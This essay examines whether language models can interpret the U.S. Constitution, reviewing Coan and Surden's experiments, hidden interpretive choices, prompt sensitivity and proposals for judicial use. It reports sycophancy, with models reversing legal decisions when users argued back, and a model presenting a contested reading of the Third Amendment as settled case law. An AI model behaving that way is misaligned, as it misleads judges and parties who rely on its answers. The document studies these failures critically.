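The Claude results support Coan and Surden's worry. The same argument was far more effective when it came as a reply to the model's own decision. The argument's quality cannot explain this difference, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept their decisions about nine times in ten when the user argued back, so language models do not inevitably reverse every answer. The improvement over GPT-4 may come from better models or from a milder prompt, since Suttle and Lillis supplied an argument without telling the model to rewrite its decision. Testing GPT-5.1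 with Coan and Surden's exact wording would help separate these two explanations.

Small models yielded to counterarguments most often in this one-sided trial. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found the opposite pattern with misleading material that looked like legal authority. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B resisted such material less well than the much smaller Qwen3 8B, so a judge cannot assume a larger model will be harder to mislead.

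When both sides are present, the model has no single user position to adopt, which Suttle and Lillis think largely neutralizes sycophancy. The better advocate still has an advantage, and some of it seems legitimate. When Suttle and Lillis set an advocate model against a copy of itself, the copy given a summary of the real parties' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, although the differences were mostly small. This suggests that legal substance, and not only style, had some influence on the judges.

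Suttle and Lillis think that how much influence an advocate should have is ultimately a political question. They call for comparisons with senior lawyers and judges, which neither they nor Coan and Surden made. Suttle and Lillis did ask two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

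## Hidden choices and the claim that judgment cannot be removed

Coan and Surden also ran a smaller comparison on the Third Amendment, which hardly anyone fights over. It forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent, and allows it in wartime only as the law prescribes. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus whether the amendment barred the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house without permission. GPT-4o answered that the amendment did not apply, because a governor is not a soldier, but that other laws would probably keep the governor out. Claude answered that the amendment did apply because, although the text refers to soldiers, "it has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government."

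### What each model decided about "soldier"

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden attribute the split to a difference in interpretive method. GPT-4o took "soldier" literally, to mean a member of the armed forces. Claude read the word in light of the amendment's purpose, which was to protect homes from government intrusion. A judge choosing between these readings would normally defend the choice in an opinion, but neither model's answer showed the user that there was a choice. Hidden discretion is a convenient name for the contestable legal choices a model makes in reaching an answer without disclosing them to the user.

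The answers involve more hidden choices than how to read "soldier." Coan and Surden also identify the choices of whether to use the original or present-day meaning and whether to count practical effects. They do not mention that the amendment originally limited only the federal government. The Supreme Court has never held that it binds the states, so a claim against a state governor might fail whatever "soldier" means. The governor of Colorado is also commander in chief of the state's military forces, so the homeowner has at least an argument even if "soldier" is read literally. Neither model's answer included either point.

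Claude's statement that the Third Amendment "has been interpreted" to cover any government agent is different because anyone can check it against the very few cases on the subject. In *Engblom v. Carey* (1982), New York had housed National Guard members in the staff residences of striking prison officers. A federal appeals court held that Guard members count as soldiers and that the amendment binds the states. In *Mitchell v. City of Henderson* (2015), a Nevada family alleged that police had taken over their homes to gain a better position against a neighbor. A federal trial judge dismissed the Third Amendment claim because city police officers are not soldiers.

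*Engblom* extended the amendment to a state's part-time troops, and *Mitchell* did not extend it to armed police, so neither supports a rule that covers every government official. Neither decision binds Colorado courts, so a judge there could still adopt Claude's reading, but could not truthfully write that the courts had already settled on it. Claude also wrote that the ban applied "even during peacetime," although the ban is strictest in peacetime.

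Coan and Surden say that neither answer was "wrong" in any straightforward sense. That is fair to the two conclusions but too generous to Claude's reasoning. Part of the disagreement looks like an ordinary mistake about case law, which a judge could catch with a search, but a judge could not settle whether to read "soldier" literally that way.

Coan and Surden also report only one answer from each model, so chance could explain the split. They print two rewordings of the question, one about "a government official like the Governor of Colorado" and one about using a home for "government purposes," and suggest that such phrases might push a model toward a different answer, but they report no results for either. They did try another version that asked for "various perspectives," and ChatGPT gave textualist, originalist, structural, privacy and federalism views. But that version also replaced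 "quartering" with "come and stay," so the request for perspectives was not the only change.

### Larger studies of unannounced choices

Later researchers have found unannounced choices in other kinds of legal question. When a user asks about taxes or a complaint procedure without naming a country, a model may assume one before interpreting any law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the language of the question influences which country's institutions a model assumes, and that even a fluent, plausible answer can assume the wrong ones. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Bignotti and Camassa, which found that GPT-4 systematically favored particular constitutional readings in complex cases instead of reflecting the range of competing positions.

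The choice of model can greatly affect the answer. For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a 2025 working paper from the legal-software company Filevine, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five leading models about efficient breach, which means breaking a contract and paying damages when that costs less than performing it. Legal theorists disagree about whether a contract is a moral promise or an option to perform or pay. On identical scenarios, the models' rates of recommending breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. Rizner, a product manager at the company, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment." The study is much stronger evidence for that view than a single pair of answers about the governor of Colorado. It also suggests that ChatGPT and Claude's agreement on all eight abortion and admissions answers may not extend to less famous disputes.

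Wording matters even when the question has little to do with values. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models on 138 scenarios about insurance coverage. In one, an accident damages the GPS device in a driver's car, and the policy covers car "accessories." The models had to say whether ordinary English speakers would consider the driver covered. The researchers gave each model every scenario in nine slightly different wordings, which changed "yes or no" to "no or yes," changed "covered" to "not covered," or swapped two lettered options.

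Such changes could lead to completely different conclusions, and Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with an interest in the result could exploit this sensitivity. The models' answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 American participants who considered the same scenarios. However, the tests differed from a judge's use of a chatbot. All of the fifteen models except GPT-4 were open-weight systems, and the researchers measured the probability that a model's next word would be yes or no instead of reading a full explanation.

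*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* comes closer to constitutional theory, although it does not show which theory a model would adopt for itself. The researchers took 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and asked ten models to predict how an unnamed justice would answer the central yes-or-no question. Given no information about the justice, the models gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched the majority in 57 percent of cases. The researchers told the models not to use the actual outcome, but concluded that the models mostly recalled it. This makes it more doubtful that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could disregard what they had learned when Coan and Surden told them to apply the law of June 2022.

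The researchers then described the justice, without giving a name, using a profile on fourteen scales, one of which ran from fixed to evolving constitutional meaning. The models' accuracy in predicting dissenters rose from 9 to 41 percent, while their accuracy for justices who wrote majority opinions fell from 91 to 83 percent. Describing a judge's philosophy therefore moved many answers away from the Court's, which supports Coan and Surden's finding that the method in the prompt can change the result.

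Politics does not obviously explain the whole effect. One scale ran from modern conservatism to modern liberalism, and when the researchers left it out, the average gain in overall accuracy fell only from about 12 percentage points to 10. But several of the other scales also involve politics, including one on whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantage. Describing a philosophy also requires judgment. Three law-trained annotators placed the opinions on the same scales, and any two of them agreed only 69 percent of the time.

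### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden draw a general conclusion from their examples, which they call the law of conservation of judgment. They compare moral and political judgment in constitutional interpretation to matter or energy. People can move it, spread it out or concentrate it, but when they squeeze it out of one part of the process, it "inevitably pops up somewhere else." As an argument, the law runs roughly as follows:

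- Judges cannot decide hard constitutional cases without some value judgment.
- A model's answer in such a case depends on the choice of model, the interpretive method and the wording of the question.
- Someone has to settle those matters, and there is no neutral way to do so.
- Value judgment therefore moves to the people who settle them, or to the model by default, and does not vanish.

The tests support the claim about dependence, and the larger studies support it better, but neither can show that hard cases require value judgment. A model's answers can vary even when a question has a correct answer. An originalist could therefore accept all of Coan and Surden's results and reply that the Constitution has a correct answer on abortion, which GPT-4 was not good enough to find. The insurance study strengthens this reply, because the models there were unstable on a question that a survey can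 answer. Coan and Surden's reasons for thinking that hard cases require value judgment come from the realist tradition in legal theory and do not depend on how language models behave.

The claim that no neutral choice is available also rests mostly on theory, but Coan and Surden make it concrete. Suppose a judge asks a model what the Constitution originally meant, and the evidence is evenly balanced. The challenger loses if the judge presumes that laws are valid, while the government loses if the judge presumes in favor of liberty. A judge must also decide how strong the evidence has to be and whether an unclear meaning counts as a meaning. The model needs a rule on each point to answer. If the judge doesn't supply one, the model will apply whatever rule its training has produced, and the judge may never learn what it was.

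A judge could try to avoid these choices by asking the model to frame the question or choose among versions of originalism. Coan and Surden answer that deciding to delegate is itself a choice. They expect justices to delegate more readily to models whose results the justices already like, in which case the justices' own values would still largely determine the outcomes.

### How much the law rules out

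The term "conservation" overstates what Coan and Surden's argument shows. In physics, a conservation law says that a measurable total stays the same. Coan and Surden concede in a footnote that their analogy is "rough and suggestive" and that nobody can readily quantify judgment. Without a measure, they cannot show that the amount of judgment stays constant, only that some will always remain. Their argument therefore rules out a machine that needs no value judgment, but not the more modest goal of many originalists, who want judges to exercise as little moral and political judgment as possible and know that they cannot eliminate it.

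The lawyer Jack Kieffaber makes a bolder formalist case in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new country in which human legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask the model whether a planned act is legal, and it will tell them exactly how it would rule if they went ahead. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of the law, must welcome this system because predictability is their central value. In his view, those who recoil from it are relying on moral beliefs that textualism was supposed to keep out of judging.

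Kieffaber asks his readers to assume that Judge.AI works, and for constitutional law, that means assuming most of what Coan and Surden dispute. Judge.AI would have to give the same answer however a citizen phrased the question, which the models in the insurance study could not do. But his example also exposes a gap in Coan and Surden's argument. Formalists object mainly to unelected judges making value judgments, and many would count it as a success if an elected legislature made those judgments instead.

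A court could try something similar on a smaller scale. It could choose one model, keep the same version, publish a single prompt that states the interpretive method and the rule for doubtful evidence, and use that prompt in every case. Whoever wrote the prompt would have great power, since replacing a short description of originalism with a long one was enough to reverse both models' answers on abortion. But they would exercise that power once, in public, before they knew who the parties were. This is consistent with the law of conservation, under which people can concentrate judgment, and the law gives no reason to think that doing so is pointless.

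Some discretion would remain from case to case. Someone would still have to describe the facts and word the legal question, and Supreme Court lawyers already put great effort into arguing over its wording. The court would also have to decide when to replace an aging model, and might be tempted to do so after a run of rulings it disliked.

Easy cases raise fewer of these problems, as Coan and Surden accept. In a short blog post, *When (and How) Should Courts Use AI?* (2024), they argue that AI is more attractive and less controversial in the lower courts, where easy cases are the norm. In their article, they suggest that models might even help sort easy cases from hard ones. Sorting also takes judgment, and the Third Amendment question shows how it could go wrong. The question looks easy, and a judge who asked only GPT-4o or only Claude would have received a confident answer and no sign that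 another model disagreed.

### Models compared with human judges

Human judges also make choices that they do not announce. Coan and Surden acknowledge that judges' true motives are often opaque even to the judges themselves. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges by researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt, which found that framing and anchoring (the pull of an initial number on a later estimate) could lead to errors. A model is easier to investigate than a judge in one respect, because a researcher can give it the same case a thousand times with one word changed, whereas a judge cannot consider a case afresh after the first time.

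Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who thinks models can already decide cases, bases his argument on this kind of comparison. He gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs from a Supreme Court term in 2024 and then called it "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now," in a passage Marginal Revolution quoted. He also wrote that, as a law clerk, Claude was easily as insightful and accurate as a human and far more efficient.

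In July 2025 Unikowsky tested Claude Opus 4 as an advocate, as Ho and Martin (2026) recount in *An AI Playground for the Courts*. He gave it the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin found many of the answers plausible but noted that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The justices seem to have noticed his work. When Unikowsky argued an arbitration case in March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked him whether the Court should ask Claude to decide it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

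The law of conservation does not refute Unikowsky, because a judge who exercises value judgment can still be slower and less accurate than a machine. Coan and Surden describe him as well informed about the technology but too enthusiastic. Their disagreement with him is largely about what it means to decide a case correctly. For a routine case, agreement among competent lawyers is a reasonable test of correctness. In a case like *Dobbs*, lawyers disagree about the test itself, and choosing one requires value judgment.

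Accountability is another reason to keep people in charge of close cases. Eric Posner, who ran the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5 described earlier, expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes. But when a decision amounts to a coin toss, he wants a human to make it so that others can argue about it, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Parties can also argue with a model, though it may give way too easily. A judge has to sign the decision and answer for it publicly, which a model cannot do.

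### Coan and Surden's advice to judges

Coan and Surden explain how judges can use chatbots rather than telling judges to avoid them. They recommend using the most capable models available and checking which one is running, because they had met people who dismissed the technology after unknowingly trying a weaker free version. They also advise judges to supply the relevant statute, precedents or briefs, but to remember that any added text can steer the answer.

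Their main precaution is to ask every question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. They don't say which answer to accept if it does, and no rule could settle that in general. A change is still a useful warning that the result depends on something the judge should decide personally. In the Third Amendment example, a judge who compared two models would have learned that the case depended on the meaning of "soldier," and could then have read *Engblom* and *Mitchell*.

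Coan and Surden also suggest asking a model for competing views and for any legal, policy or value assumptions behind its answer. They think models are fairly good at identifying such assumptions, even though the resulting list does not describe how the model reached its answer. The list might well have included GPT-4o's literal reading of "soldier." It would be less likely to include Claude's claim about earlier interpretations, because Claude had presented that claim as settled law. Judges therefore also need to double-check a model's answers, as Coan and Surden advise.

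Coan and Surden would limit most use of the models to modest tasks for now. They think models are most reliable when summarizing legal documents, answering questions about them and setting out different points of view. A judge with dozens of pending motions might use a model to learn an unfamiliar area of law, then decide without it.
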